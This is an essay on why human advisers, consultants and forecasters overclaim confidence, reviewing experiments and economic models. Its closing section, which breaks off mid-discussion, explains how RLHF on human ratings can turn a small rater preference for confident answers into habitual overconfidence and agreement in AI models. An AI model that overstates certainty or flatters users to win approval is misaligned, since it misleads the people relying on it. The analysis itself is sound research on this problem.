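This is probably because an adviser with one customer needs only to seem better than no advice. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 40% chance that the weight falls in her best range. A customer with little idea of the answer might well pay for her estimate. But if three rivals claim to be 50%, 60% and 70% sure, her honest 40% may attract nobody, and the easiest way to win buyers is to claim more than 70%. Her rivals have the same reason to raise their claims.

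Competition also drove overconfidence in a third study, even though the advisers varied in quality and the good ones might have won on merit without exaggerating.

An eight-round game leaves out much of what restrains a real consultancy, such as a reputation built over decades. But the buyers in the game also had advantages that consulting clients lack. They repeatedly bought advice on the same kind of question and could soon see who had been wrong.

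### Do people punish confident advisers who are wrong?

Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found in 2007 and 2008 that overconfidence can backfire. They asked people to judge witnesses in made-up court cases. When witnesses turned out to have made an error, confident ones lost much more credibility than hesitant ones. The researchers concluded that people assume others are well calibrated until evidence shows otherwise, and then judge them by whether their confidence was justified.

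In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tried to explain why confidence helps advisers in some experiments and hurts them in others. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Each participant received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser claimed to be either about 95% or about 30% sure, and was either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight after each photograph.

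Confidence made advisers more credible only when they were right. On a five-point scale of credibility, the confident accurate adviser scored 4.00 and the hesitant accurate one 3.67. Among the inaccurate advisers, the confident one scored 2.23 and the hesitant one 2.84. For the next five photographs, the researchers removed the confidence ratings and the feedback. Participants followed the previously accurate advisers more closely, and how confident those advisers had been made no detectable difference.

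In a second experiment, with 377 participants, Sah and colleagues varied how easily people could find out whether the adviser was right. One group was told for free after each photograph, a second was never told, and a third could buy the information for one lottery ticket. Participants could earn at most two tickets per photograph. The table shows how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the adviser's, where 0 means they ignored the advice and 1 means they adopted it completely.

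| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser | Did the adviser's accuracy make a detectable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | Yes |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | No |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | No |

With free feedback, the difference in how closely people followed confident and hesitant advisers was small enough to be due to chance. Without free feedback, people followed the confident adviser much more closely, whether or not the advice was right.

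The group that could buy feedback was more like real clients, who can find out whether advice worked but have to pay for an evaluation. Only 44% of this group ever bought any feedback. The share was 53% among those with a hesitant adviser and 35% among those with a confident one. Sah and colleagues had assigned the advisers at random, so the confidence itself seems to have discouraged people from checking. An overconfident adviser may therefore be both more persuasive and less likely to be found out.

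Feedback makes it easy to catch an adviser who claims to be 95% sure and is wrong five times in a row, but a company that hires a strategy firm can rarely tell whether the advice worked. Its position is closer to that of the participants who received no feedback, so the free-feedback results don't show that overconfident consultants will soon lose their clients.

### Sounding sure and admitting uncertainty

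*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) found that honest advisers can often tell the truth and keep their clients, though the experiments above might suggest otherwise. Across 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event and then either rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

Many of the studies used sports results. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes some advisers who said that the Chicago Cubs would win a baseball game and others who said the same but began with "I am not sure". Participants thought less of the advisers who said they were not sure.

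Other advisers expressed uncertainty about the game rather than about themselves. They said that the Cubs had a 57% chance of winning, that the Cubs were more likely to win, or that two basketball teams would score between 197 and 217 points in total. Participants rated this advice at least as highly as advice that expressed no uncertainty. When choosing between two advisers, most preferred the one who gave uncertain advice. The one exception was "probably", which participants disliked when an otherwise confident adviser used it.

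In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether people would act on uncertain advice as well as approve of it. In 12 studies with 17,615 participants, people predicted sports results, deaths from Covid-19 or other people's preferences. They then saw a forecast from a statistical model or, in two of the studies, a human adviser. Some saw only a best guess, for example that two American football teams would score 45 points in total. Others were also told there was a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60.

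In most of the studies, participants chose whether to submit their own prediction or the adviser's, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. In 11 of the 12, they followed the advice more when it came with a range, although the difference was not always statistically significant. The result did not depend on whether the range was narrow or wide, whether the advice was good, or whether people knew the adviser's record. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a range makes the adviser more believable to people who know the world is uncertain. People whose own guess falls outside the range may also conclude that they have made a mistake.

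Much of the apparent conflict with earlier research disappears if one distinguishes how confidently an adviser speaks from how certain the advice is. An adviser can say "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" with complete assurance, even though the outcome is uncertain. An adviser who says "I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" sounds hesitant and doesn't tell the client how likely a win is. People seem to dislike a hesitant manner much more than uncertain advice.

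This distinction doesn't explain all of the results. The advisers in Price and Stone's experiments and in Radzevick and Moore's markets all expressed their confidence in numbers and differed in the content of their advice, but people still preferred the ones who claimed to be surer. This may be because people were making a different comparison. In the sports studies, a participant could compare a 57% chance with a flat prediction, and the percentage gave her more information. When every adviser gives a percentage, the one with the lowest figure may look the least informed. This would fit all the studies, but it is only a guess.

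If it is right, the consultant from the retail chain could safely say that coaching would raise success by 0 to 20 points, as long as she said it firmly. She might still lose the contract to a rival who claimed to be 90% sure of a 20-point gain.

Forecasts also differ from causal claims. Sports fans know that nobody can be sure who will win, and they will see the result within hours. A client may be less willing to accept that an expensive programme could have no effect, and may never find out whether it did. The sports studies are good evidence that people can tolerate uncertainty, but weaker evidence that a board would pay an adviser who expresses it.

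### Are satisfied clients better off?

A long-running American study suggests that people often can't tell afterwards whether an adviser has helped them, which makes the adviser's confidence matter more. In the 1930s Richard Cabot, a Harvard physician, set up a programme to prevent delinquency among boys in Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts. Psychologists sorted 650 boys into similar pairs, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair would have a counsellor. Wartime shortages later reduced the study to 506 boys.

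The programme was generous, as Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) describe in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*. Counsellors visited the boys about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They tutored them, took them on trips, encouraged them to go to summer camps, and advised their families. Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime.

In the 1970s the criminologist Joan McCord traced about 480 of the men. About two-thirds of those who had been in the programme felt it had helped them, according to NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995), and most had fond memories of their counsellors. But Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study* reports that they had done no better than the control group on any outcome and worse on several, including alcoholism, mental illness and death before 35.

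The evidence that the programme did harm is weaker than the evidence that it didn't help. McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, so a few differences could have arisen by chance. The boys with counsellors also happened to be more likely to have an absent father (31% compared with 23%). When Welsh and colleagues followed the men into old age, they found no significant difference in mortality. Eighteen men from the programme and 14 from the control group had died before they were 40. Welsh told Northeastern University's news service that the previous finding on early deaths "might have been a singular event".

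Whether or not the programme did harm, the men's gratitude was not evidence that it had improved their later lives, because they could not know how their lives would have gone without a counsellor. Many may simply have valued the friendship, which was a real benefit that would not appear in records of crime and illness.

Students have a similar problem when they rate their teachers. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied the US Air Force Academy, which assigned students to professors at random and required them to take a sequence of courses. The researchers could therefore measure how much students learned from a professor by how well they did later in more advanced classes. Orzel, in *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated*, puts the number of students at over 10,000.

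Professors with good ratings tended to have students who did well in the current course, but the ratings were a poor guide to how students did in later courses. In mathematics, Carrell and West found that professors whose students did well in the introductory course tended to have students who did worse in later ones. Students of more experienced professors tended to do worse in the introductory course and better later. This may be because some professors prepared students for the exam while others taught them to understand the subject.

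Random assignment rules out that popular professors attracted better students. The main weakness is that the results come from a single military academy, where professors and students may be unusual. The negative relationship between current and later performance was also small, so it doesn't follow that universities should hire the professors students like least. Students' ratings were much more informative about results they had already seen than about results that came later.

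The evidence from medicine is more dramatic but harder to interpret. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Joshua Fenton and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of nearly 52,000 American adults. The most satisfied quarter of patients spent about 9% more on health care than the least satisfied quarter and had a 26% higher risk of death over the next few years. Some patients may be satisfied because their doctors agree to unnecessary tests and drugs, which can do harm.

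But the study did not randomly assign patients to doctors who were better or worse at satisfying them. Seriously ill patients may see their doctors more often and become attached to them, and they are also more likely to die. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for patients' health and previous use of care, but a survey can easily miss how frail someone is. The study is a good reason not to treat satisfaction as a measure of medical quality, but it is weak evidence that pleasing patients causes more deaths.

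For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar trained people to pose as clients and sent them to financial advisers in the Boston area with different imaginary portfolios. The advisers often encouraged clients who wanted to buy whatever had recently gone up. They also recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio. Yet most of the pretend clients said they would be willing to go back with their own money.

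The study's main weakness is that the researchers did not follow anyone's investments. They judged the advice by standard principles of finance, which favour low fees and diversification. Those principles have strong support, but the researchers couldn't tell from a single meeting what an adviser would have done for a client over many years. An adviser might also help a nervous client in ways the study didn't measure, such as by persuading her to start saving.

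### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

Without feedback, people can still compare an adviser's answers with their own, which works better than it may sound. Jaquiery's *Psychology of advisor choice* describes an experiment in which people briefly saw two boxes and decided which contained more dots. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 71% of the time. One adviser was right 80% of the time and another 60%.

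A participant and the better adviser will both be right on about 57% of questions (0.71 × 0.80) and both wrong on about 6% (0.29 × 0.20), so they will agree on about 63%. By the same calculation, a participant will agree with the worse adviser on about 54%. A participant can therefore identify the better adviser without learning any correct answers, by comparing how often they agree with each one.

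People may also reward advisers for agreeing with them when agreement is unrelated to accuracy. Jaquiery describes an experiment by Niccolò Pescetelli and Nick Yeung (2021), who compared advisers who were equally accurate but agreed with participants more or less often. When participants received no feedback, the advisers who agreed more often had more influence. Participants may have treated agreement as a sign of accuracy, or just liked it. Favouring those advisers did them no harm in this case, because the advisers were equally good.

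A client who favours agreement gets bad advice when the adviser shares the client's mistakes. Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues tested this in *The Expert and the Charlatan* with 272 students at two British universities. The students answered 11 multiple-choice questions about economic policy and saw the answers of two computerised advisers. In most sessions, the "expert" had an 85% chance of giving the answer that academic economists agreed on. The "charlatan" always gave the most popular answer from an earlier survey of ordinary people, which was correct for only six of the 11 questions.

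The students knew the advisers' overall accuracy levels, but not which adviser had which level. They had to choose one to answer all the questions for them. In the first experiment, only 15% chose the expert.

In the second experiment, the researchers explained exactly how the charlatan picked its answers, but still only about 28% of students chose the expert. The students should have been able to identify the expert from how often each adviser agreed with them. On average, 63% of people in the survey had given the popular answer, so a typical student would agree with the charlatan on about 63% of the questions. By the researchers' formula, a student who was right 47% of the time would agree with the expert on only about 43%. The adviser who agreed with a student less was therefore probably the expert, but to see this, students had to accept that they knew no more about economics than most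 people.

The researchers then revealed the correct answers one at a time and let students switch advisers. This feedback helped slowly, and by the last question only 46% of students in the first experiment and 52% in the second were using the expert.

The test was difficult because the researchers chose questions on which the popular answer was often wrong, and in a few sessions the charlatan happened to do as well as the expert. Students also could not ask the advisers to explain their reasoning, though explanations might have helped the expert. The result probably exaggerates how often people prefer bad advice in general, but it is a fair warning about subjects where most people share a mistaken belief.

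Business advice may be one of these subjects. Suppose thousands of managers have read the same bestseller and believe a strong culture causes high profits. A consultant who agrees will seem knowledgeable to most of them. One who says that high profits may instead make a culture look strong will seem to have missed something obvious.

### What happens when ratings come before results

Suppose a consultancy promotes the advisers whose clients rate them highest at the end of each project, before anyone knows whether the advice worked. The average credibility ratings in Sah and colleagues' second experiment suggest what would happen. Without feedback, confident advisers scored 3.54 and hesitant ones 3.20, while accurate advisers scored 3.34 and inaccurate ones 3.40. The consultancy would promote people for their confidence and learn nothing about their accuracy. With free feedback, accurate advisers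 scored 4.34 and inaccurate ones 2.69, so ratings collected after the results were known would be very useful.

This can happen without anyone lying, because some advisers sincerely believe they know more than they do, and clients would rate them as highly as advisers who exaggerate on purpose. Clients would also tend to favour advisers who confirmed what the clients already thought. An adviser whose work took five years to show results would get no credit for it, like the professors whose students did well only in later courses.

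Collecting more ratings would not solve the problem. If clients' errors were random, they would cancel out over hundreds of projects, and the best advisers would receive the highest ratings. But if most clients are impressed by the same confident manner, or share the same mistaken belief, more ratings will only make the consultancy promote the wrong people more consistently.

Gaertig and Simmons's results suggest that advisers selected in this way could still express uncertainty through ranges and probabilities, as long as they sounded sure of them. But people who rate advice before the outcome is known can't tell whether a stated 80% should have been 60%, so their ratings would do little to keep the probabilities accurate. An AI model trained on people's ratings should face the same pressures whenever the raters can't check whether its answers are right.

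## Which incentives produce confident causal claims?

Clients who can't check advice tend to reward advisers for sounding sure and for agreeing with the client. That gives advisers a reason to exaggerate, but they also have reputations to protect, and some economic models of advice predict that they will be too cautious. Whether advisers benefit from exaggerating depends largely on how often clients trace failures back to them.

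### When overclaiming pays

Suppose an honest adviser has a 40% chance of winning a contract worth 100, so she can expect to earn 40. A rival who overclaims has a 60% chance. His advice is wrong 40% of the time, and he loses 300 in later business if the client traces the error to him. If clients trace a share *q* of his errors, he can expect to earn

0.6 × 100 − 0.6 × 0.4 × 300 × *q* = 60 − 72*q*.

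This is more than 40 if *q* is below about 28%. If clients trace one error in ten, he earns 52.8 on average, about a third more than the honest adviser. If they trace half, he earns only 24.

The figures are invented, and the threshold moves a lot when they change.

| Change to the example | Overclaiming pays if clients trace fewer than |
|---|---|
| None | 28% of errors |
| Overclaiming raises the chance of winning only to 50% | 17% |
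| The adviser personally bears only half of the lost business | 56% |
| The honest adviser is also wrong 40% of the time and loses as much for each traced error | 83% |

The third row applies to a consultant who expects to change firms before the results arrive. The last row may matter even more. In the original example, the honest adviser loses nothing when she is wrong, perhaps because she gave a range and the client remembers it. But if clients punish every bad outcome equally, admitting uncertainty gives her little protection.

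Nobody seems to have measured *q* for real consultants. The Belgian study suggests it is low, since most clients had stopped buying consulting within a year and their later results varied far too much to judge one project by them. The gap between 40% and 60% is plausible, because confident advisers in the advice-market experiments attracted more buyers before anyone had seen a result.

### Does slow feedback make advisers overconfident?

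If weak feedback causes overconfidence, advisers should be less overconfident on questions that are answered soon. Economic forecasters provide a test of this, because the Philadelphia Fed asks a panel of them every quarter how likely various outcomes are. Marco Del Negro, an economist at the New York Fed, analysed their answers from 1982 to 2022, according to Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024). The New York Fed reports that the forecasters' stated uncertainty was on average in line with the size of their errors for forecasts up to a year ahead, but that they were overconfident about anything further out.

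A less flattering study of the same survey covered 16,559 forecasts made since 1968. It found that forecasters were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). Even when they were completely certain, they were right only two-thirds of the time. The two studies used different measures, with one counting correct answers and the other looking at the size of errors, but together they suggest that prompt feedback reduces overconfidence without eliminating it.

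*Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking* (Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao, 2026) compares the earnings and capital spending forecasts that the same stock analysts made for the same companies on the same day. An analyst who raises her forecast has reacted too little to the news if results tend to come in above the new forecast, and too much if they tend to fall short of it. The analysts reacted too little when forecasting earnings, which companies report quickly and which count heavily in analysts' evaluations. They reacted too much when forecasting capital spending, which is slower to appear, harder to verify and less important to their careers.

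The analysts were the same people, so personality can't explain the difference. But earnings and capital spending differ in other ways, and overreacting to news isn't quite the same as claiming too much certainty. Analysts who had followed a company for longer overreacted more on capital spending, which Banerjee and colleagues attribute to weaker scrutiny of senior staff.

Forecasters see the number they were trying to predict, but an adviser who makes a causal claim may never face such a test, because the claim depends on what would have happened otherwise. The psychologist Philip Tetlock discusses this in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of his 2005 book on expert judgement. When nobody found the weapons that supporters of the Iraq war had predicted, some replied that the weapons would still turn up. Others said it had been prudent to overestimate the threat, or that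 critics failed to see how badly things would have gone with Saddam Hussein still in power. Some of these replies may have been reasonable, but nobody can check the last one. In the fee example, *q* could be close to zero even though everyone saw what happened.

### Do confident experts become famous?

Tetlock spent about 20 years collecting predictions from people who advised or commented on politics and economics. Begley's *Why pundits get things wrong* reports 82,361 predictions from 284 experts. The experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience, and for each question they gave probabilities for three possible outcomes. According to Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, they beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates but barely did better than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his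 book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events the experts were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time.

Experts were no more accurate when they had more years of experience or worked in their own specialty, but their style of thinking did matter. Tetlock borrowed two terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, calling people who explain everything with one big idea hedgehogs and people who draw on many smaller ideas foxes. Foxes made fewer mistakes. The most overconfident experts were those who expected dramatic change. In the ten-year forecasts reported in Tetlock's *The problem with punditry*, optimists gave an average probability of 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time.

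Tetlock argues that the media reward confident claims. A television producer choosing between an expert who predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia and one who expects more of the same will probably invite the first. Tetlock's data support a moderate version of this argument. In *Expert political judgment* (Tetlock, 2006), experts who weighed both sides of a question were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent (0.28). A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in prominence, which means many careful experts must also be well known. Begley calls fame the best predictor of inaccuracy, but by Collins's account only the scale from fox to hedgehog separated accurate experts from inaccurate ones.

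The study also can't show that the prospect of fame makes anyone exaggerate. Tetlock thinks overconfident experts both attract attention and seek it. Journalists may simply be finding people who were already overconfident, in which case the public would still get the same bad forecasts.

Bold experts may also benefit from how people remember predictions. Tetlock said in WNYC Studios' *The guessing game* that hedgehogs made more than their share of the most far-sighted predictions, although they did worse on average. Someone who confidently predicts ten unrelated events, each with a 10% chance of happening, has a 65% chance of being right at least once, and a consultant could advertise that success for years.

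### Agreeing with the client

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how a sensible attempt to reward hard work can produce flattery. Suppose the director of the retail chain hires a consultant to estimate the effect of coaching. She can't verify his estimate, but she has a rough idea of her own, so she pays him a bonus if his figure is close to hers. If he doesn't know what she thinks, his best approach is to study the question carefully, because two people looking for the same truth tend to reach similar answers. But if he finds out that she expects 20 points, he can earn the bonus by moving his estimate towards 20, and she then takes the repetition of her own opinion as confirmation.

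The director could remove the bonus, but then the worker would have less reason to do the work. Prendergast concludes that a firm may sometimes be better off without incentive pay, because honest advice from a less motivated worker can be worth more than flattery from a motivated one.

This model predicts that consultants will agree with their clients, which leads to overconfidence mainly when clients already hold a strong causal belief, such as the belief that culture drives profits. A consultant who wants to please a sceptical director will instead play down a programme that works.

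The Boston financial advisers fit the model only partly. They went along with clients who chased recent gains but not with those who already held low-fee funds, so they seem to have agreed with clients when it cost them nothing.

An adviser who wants nearly the same thing as the client can still have a reason to mislead her by recommending whatever looks convincing. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who differs from the client only in that he ignores the value of her alternative, such as doing nothing. For example, a new stock system might help the chain more than coaching, but the director finds the benefits of coaching easier to believe. If the consultant expects her to reject the stock system and do nothing, he may recommend coaching, though both would prefer the stock system.

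### Safety in saying what others say

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, explained why managers who care about their reputations may ignore what they know and copy each other. Their model assumed that capable managers tend to make the same mistakes because they see the same evidence. A manager who is wrong alone therefore looks incompetent, while a shared mistake can be put down to bad luck. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment with the same title, showed that managers can benefit from copying even if capable managers don't tend to make the same mistakes.

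Suppose two consultants report, one after the other, on whether companies should make a certain kind of acquisition. Each is equally likely to be good or bad at the job and doesn't know which. A good consultant's research points to the right answer 80% of the time and a bad one's only 50%, so research is right 65% of the time overall. Everyone initially thinks the acquisition has a 60% chance of success. The first consultant's research is favourable and she recommends the acquisition, which raises the estimate to about 74%. The second consultant's research is unfavourable, which brings the estimate back to 60%.

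He has a 40% chance of being proved right if he reports his own finding and a 60% chance if he copies hers. Clients who take reports at face value will later put the chance that he is good at 62% if he was right and 29% if he was wrong, so copying is better for his reputation. If success would earn his client £1 million and failure would cost £2 million, the client loses £200,000 on average by following the copied advice.

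Suppose a second consultant would repeat the first one's recommendation whatever he found. A perfectly rational client would realise this and learn nothing from the second report. A less careful client would treat the two recommendations as independent and become more certain. Copying can therefore create overconfidence even if neither report exaggerates.

The desire to be safe can also make individual advisers cautious. In the model that Banerjee and colleagues use, an analyst is penalized both for being wrong and for departing from the consensus. If departing from the consensus matters half as much as being wrong, an analyst who estimates 12 will publish 11 when the consensus is 9. This is one explanation for why analysts react too little when they forecast earnings.

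In *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002) show that, in equilibrium, experts who want to seem well informed can communicate only whether their evidence is better or worse than expected, not how strong it is. Suppose clients expect coaching to add 5 points, and a consultant's research suggests 20. Given what was already known, her best estimate might be 10. If her client will later learn the true effect and judge her research by how close it came, she has an incentive to report a finding nearer 10. Clients will expect this, so they can't take her figures at face value.

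Their theory therefore predicts vague advice, but consultants often make precise promises. The theory probably fails here mainly because it assumes that clients learn the truth and interpret advice rationally. A rational client who never learned the truth would ignore an expert who cared only about her reputation. But in Sah and colleagues' experiment, people who got no feedback followed confident advisers more closely. Concern for reputation probably makes stock analysts cautious, because investors check their forecasts within months, and leads consultants to exaggerate when nobody checks their advice.

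Reputation may also affect established advisers differently. The model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts that highly regarded experts will copy others less, because they trust their own information more and can better survive a bad outcome.

Clients may also want protection from blame. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) sums up the logic of copying as "share the blame", and a director who closes a plant can share it with a famous consultancy. A report that firmly recommends closure seems more useful for this than one that says closure might save nothing. But a report that gives a range of possible savings could also protect her, since she could later say that everyone knew the risks. The evidence that clients hire consultants for protection comes mainly from opinions, such as those in the Belgian survey of academics and consultants. This incentive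 remains the least tested of those in this section.

### "The client needs a point"

Some advisers say openly that clients won't accept uncertainty. When Manski presented his early work on ranges at a conference in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected that an adviser couldn't offer a range, because "the client needs a point". Douglas Holtz-Eakin, the former CBO director whose rival estimate of the health care law also lacked a range, told Manski in 2010 that Congress would be highly displeased if the CBO expressed uncertainty in its official predictions. In a story that may be apocryphal, President Lyndon Johnson rejected a forecast range by saying, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." The economist Oskar Morgenstern wrote in 1963 that statistical agencies defended their figures too strongly because doubts could cost them funding.

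These are anecdotes, and Manski says he has heard many casual remarks about such incentives but knows of no systematic research on them. Still, advisers may suppress uncertainty because they believe clients dislike it, even if most clients would accept it.

Manski considers three arguments that false certainty could be good for its recipients. One is that people can't cope with uncertainty. He replies that intolerance of uncertainty is a feature of generalised anxiety disorder, which affects at most about 7% of people in their lifetime. This isn't very convincing, because board members can dislike a range of estimates without having an anxiety disorder. His better evidence is that most people give sensible probabilities when surveys ask about their own futures. In Gaertig and Simmons's experiments, people often preferred advice with ranges, which supports him more directly.

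Another argument is that a single number makes decisions simpler, which Manski accepts in some cases. Suppose a manager scores outcomes from 0 to 1 and is 80% sure of one scenario, in which her best option scores 0.9 and the next best 0.5. Even if that best option scores 0 in every other scenario, its expected score is at least 0.72. No alternative can have an expected score above 0.60, so she loses nothing by ignoring the other scenarios. If she is only 60% sure, the option's expected score could be as low as 0.54 and an alternative's as high as 0.70, so ignoring the other scenarios could lower her expected score by as much as 0.16.

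Treating one number as certain also rules out hedging and learning. If the retail chain accepts that coaching adds 20 points, it will coach everyone. If it accepts that the effect could be anywhere from −40 to +60, and has the option of coaching only some of its managers, it would coach 60% of them under the minimax regret rule. Its largest possible shortfall compared with the best choice would then be 24 points, rather than the 40 it risks by coaching everyone. If it also chose those managers by lottery, it would find out whether coaching works.

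The last argument is that people need a shared figure to coordinate their decisions. Manski thinks this is right for accounting. The United States can't divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states without agreeing on one population figure for each. But an official figure doesn't have to be presented as exact. Under American accounting standards, accountants should describe an estimate as an estimate and explain its limits. Climate scientists also publish numerical estimates of their uncertainty, and the Bank of England shows its growth forecasts as a fan of possible paths.

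### Do advisers believe their own claims?

The discussion so far applies to advisers who know that their evidence is weaker than they make it sound. But many advisers may believe what they tell clients. It is hard to tell from the advice alone whether an adviser believes it, but we would expect the two kinds of adviser to behave differently when they have nothing to sell.

The best evidence that advisers believe their own advice is how they invest their own money. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) compared the personal investments of a large sample of Canadian financial advisers with those of their clients. The advisers traded often, chased past returns and bought expensive funds, just as they told their clients to do. Their returns after fees were about −3% a year, similar to their clients'. They continued to invest this way after leaving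 the industry, which suggests they weren't just setting an example to win clients' trust.

People can also be overconfident when they have no client to impress. *The trouble with overconfidence* reports that when volunteers give ranges they are 90% sure contain the answer to a factual question, the ranges contain it less than half the time. Tetlock's experts gave their overconfident forecasts to a researcher, not to a television audience. The Philadelphia Fed doesn't reveal which forecaster gave which answer in its survey, so the forecasters have little to gain from exaggerating.

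The survey's forecasters change their predictions too much from one quarter to the next. In *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, Broer and Kohlhas note that this could be either a bias or a strategy. The forecasters also overreact to some public news and underreact to other news, which is hard to explain with existing theories of either kind. This pattern fits forecasters who trust their own information too much. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* by separating forecasters' responses to public news from the rest of their revisions.

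Strategic exaggeration is easier to detect when the same person tells different audiences different things. Some stock analysts issue a relatively optimistic recommendation and a relatively low earnings forecast for the same company on the same day. It is hard to see how one sincere opinion could produce both. Li and Xing (2019), in *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, found that these analysts' forecasts were less accurate, but that the practice helped them keep their jobs or avoid demotion. The researchers who studied consulting in English hospitals were also more certain in public than in their paper, but they may have believed more than they could prove.

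Each explanation is probably right for some advisers. Incentives can matter even when every adviser is sincere, because clients who prefer confidence will tend to hire people who overestimate what they know.

Sincere advisers are also harder to deter. Suppose the overclaiming adviser in the fee example believes he is wrong only 10% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. He expects to earn 60 − 18*q*, which is still 42 if clients trace every error. Honesty would earn him 40, so the threat of losing business won't change what he says until he learns how often he is wrong.

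## Does training AI on human approval reward confidence?

Companies that train AI models on people's choices between answers face much the same problem as a consultancy that promotes advisers based on early client ratings. This training can make a model sound more certain than it should, mainly because raters, and the software that imitates them, give lower scores to hesitant-sounding answers. Other parts of training can also reward overconfidence, and nobody has measured how much each part contributes.

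### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This base model can continue a document but doesn't reliably answer questions, so the developer trains it further on good example answers from people or other models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. Raters, who may be paid crowdworkers or ordinary users, each read a question with two answers and pick the one they think is better.

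The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a single score. Training adjusts these scores until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible. It relies on a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

odds that a rater chooses A over B = e^(score of A − score of B)

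The reward model gives each answer a score, *R*, and the function σ converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater will choose one answer over the other. Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the rater will choose the higher-scoring answer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual training rule, which is to minimise the average of a loss, −log σ(*R*(chosen) − *R*(rejected)). If the model gave the rater's actual choice a probability of 80%, the loss is 0.22. If it gave that choice only 20%, the loss is 1.61, and training changes the scores more.

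Finally, the main model writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This alone could push the main model towards strange text that happens to score well, so the developer subtracts a penalty from the score that grows as the model moves away from how it answered before this stage. A weight, usually written β, scales the penalty.

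### How a 60% preference can become a 98% habit

Suppose the director of the retail chain asks an AI model whether coaching works. Its two possible answers differ only in confidence. One is that coaching will raise success by 20 points, and the other is that the gain could be anywhere from 0 to 20. At first the model gives each answer half the time. Raters can't check either one, and they prefer the confident one 60% of the time.

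The odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5, so the reward model learns a gap of ln(1.5) = 0.405 between the two scores. If *p* is the share of the time that the main model gives the confident answer, training tries to maximise

0.405*p* − β × [*p* ln(*p*/0.5) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/0.5)].

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new mix of answers has moved from the old one. The maximum is where ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 0.405/β. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds of the confident answer are e^4.05, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives it 98% of the time. Moving from 50% to 98% adds 0.196 to the average score and only 0.061 to the penalty.

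In general, ideal training multiplies the model's original odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. The table shows how often the model would give the confident answer after training if it started from an even split.

| Raters who prefer the confident answer | Penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 0.2 | Penalty weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
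| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% |

The result would change if raters could sometimes recognise an overclaim. Suppose they recognise it in one case in four and then always choose the careful answer. They would choose the confident answer 45% of the time, and with a weight of 0.1 the model would learn to give it 12% of the time. If they recognised it in one case in six, they would choose each answer equally often. As with the consultant's fees, a modest amount of checking can reverse the incentive, but here the check has to happen before the rater chooses.

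Real training rarely gets as far as 98%. Two answers usually differ in accuracy, length and detail as well as confidence, and those differences can outweigh a gap of 0.405. The reward model also has to estimate the gap from choices about other questions, so it may miss or exaggerate it. The main model learns only from answers it produces, and developers normally stop well before the optimum. They also combine raters' preferences with other rewards. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says it also considers whether answers are correct and safe. The example shows how strongly the method can amplify a small preference, but it doesn't predict what any particular model will do.

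### What raters choose

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had AI models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the writing, and another marked errors. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate the true rate.

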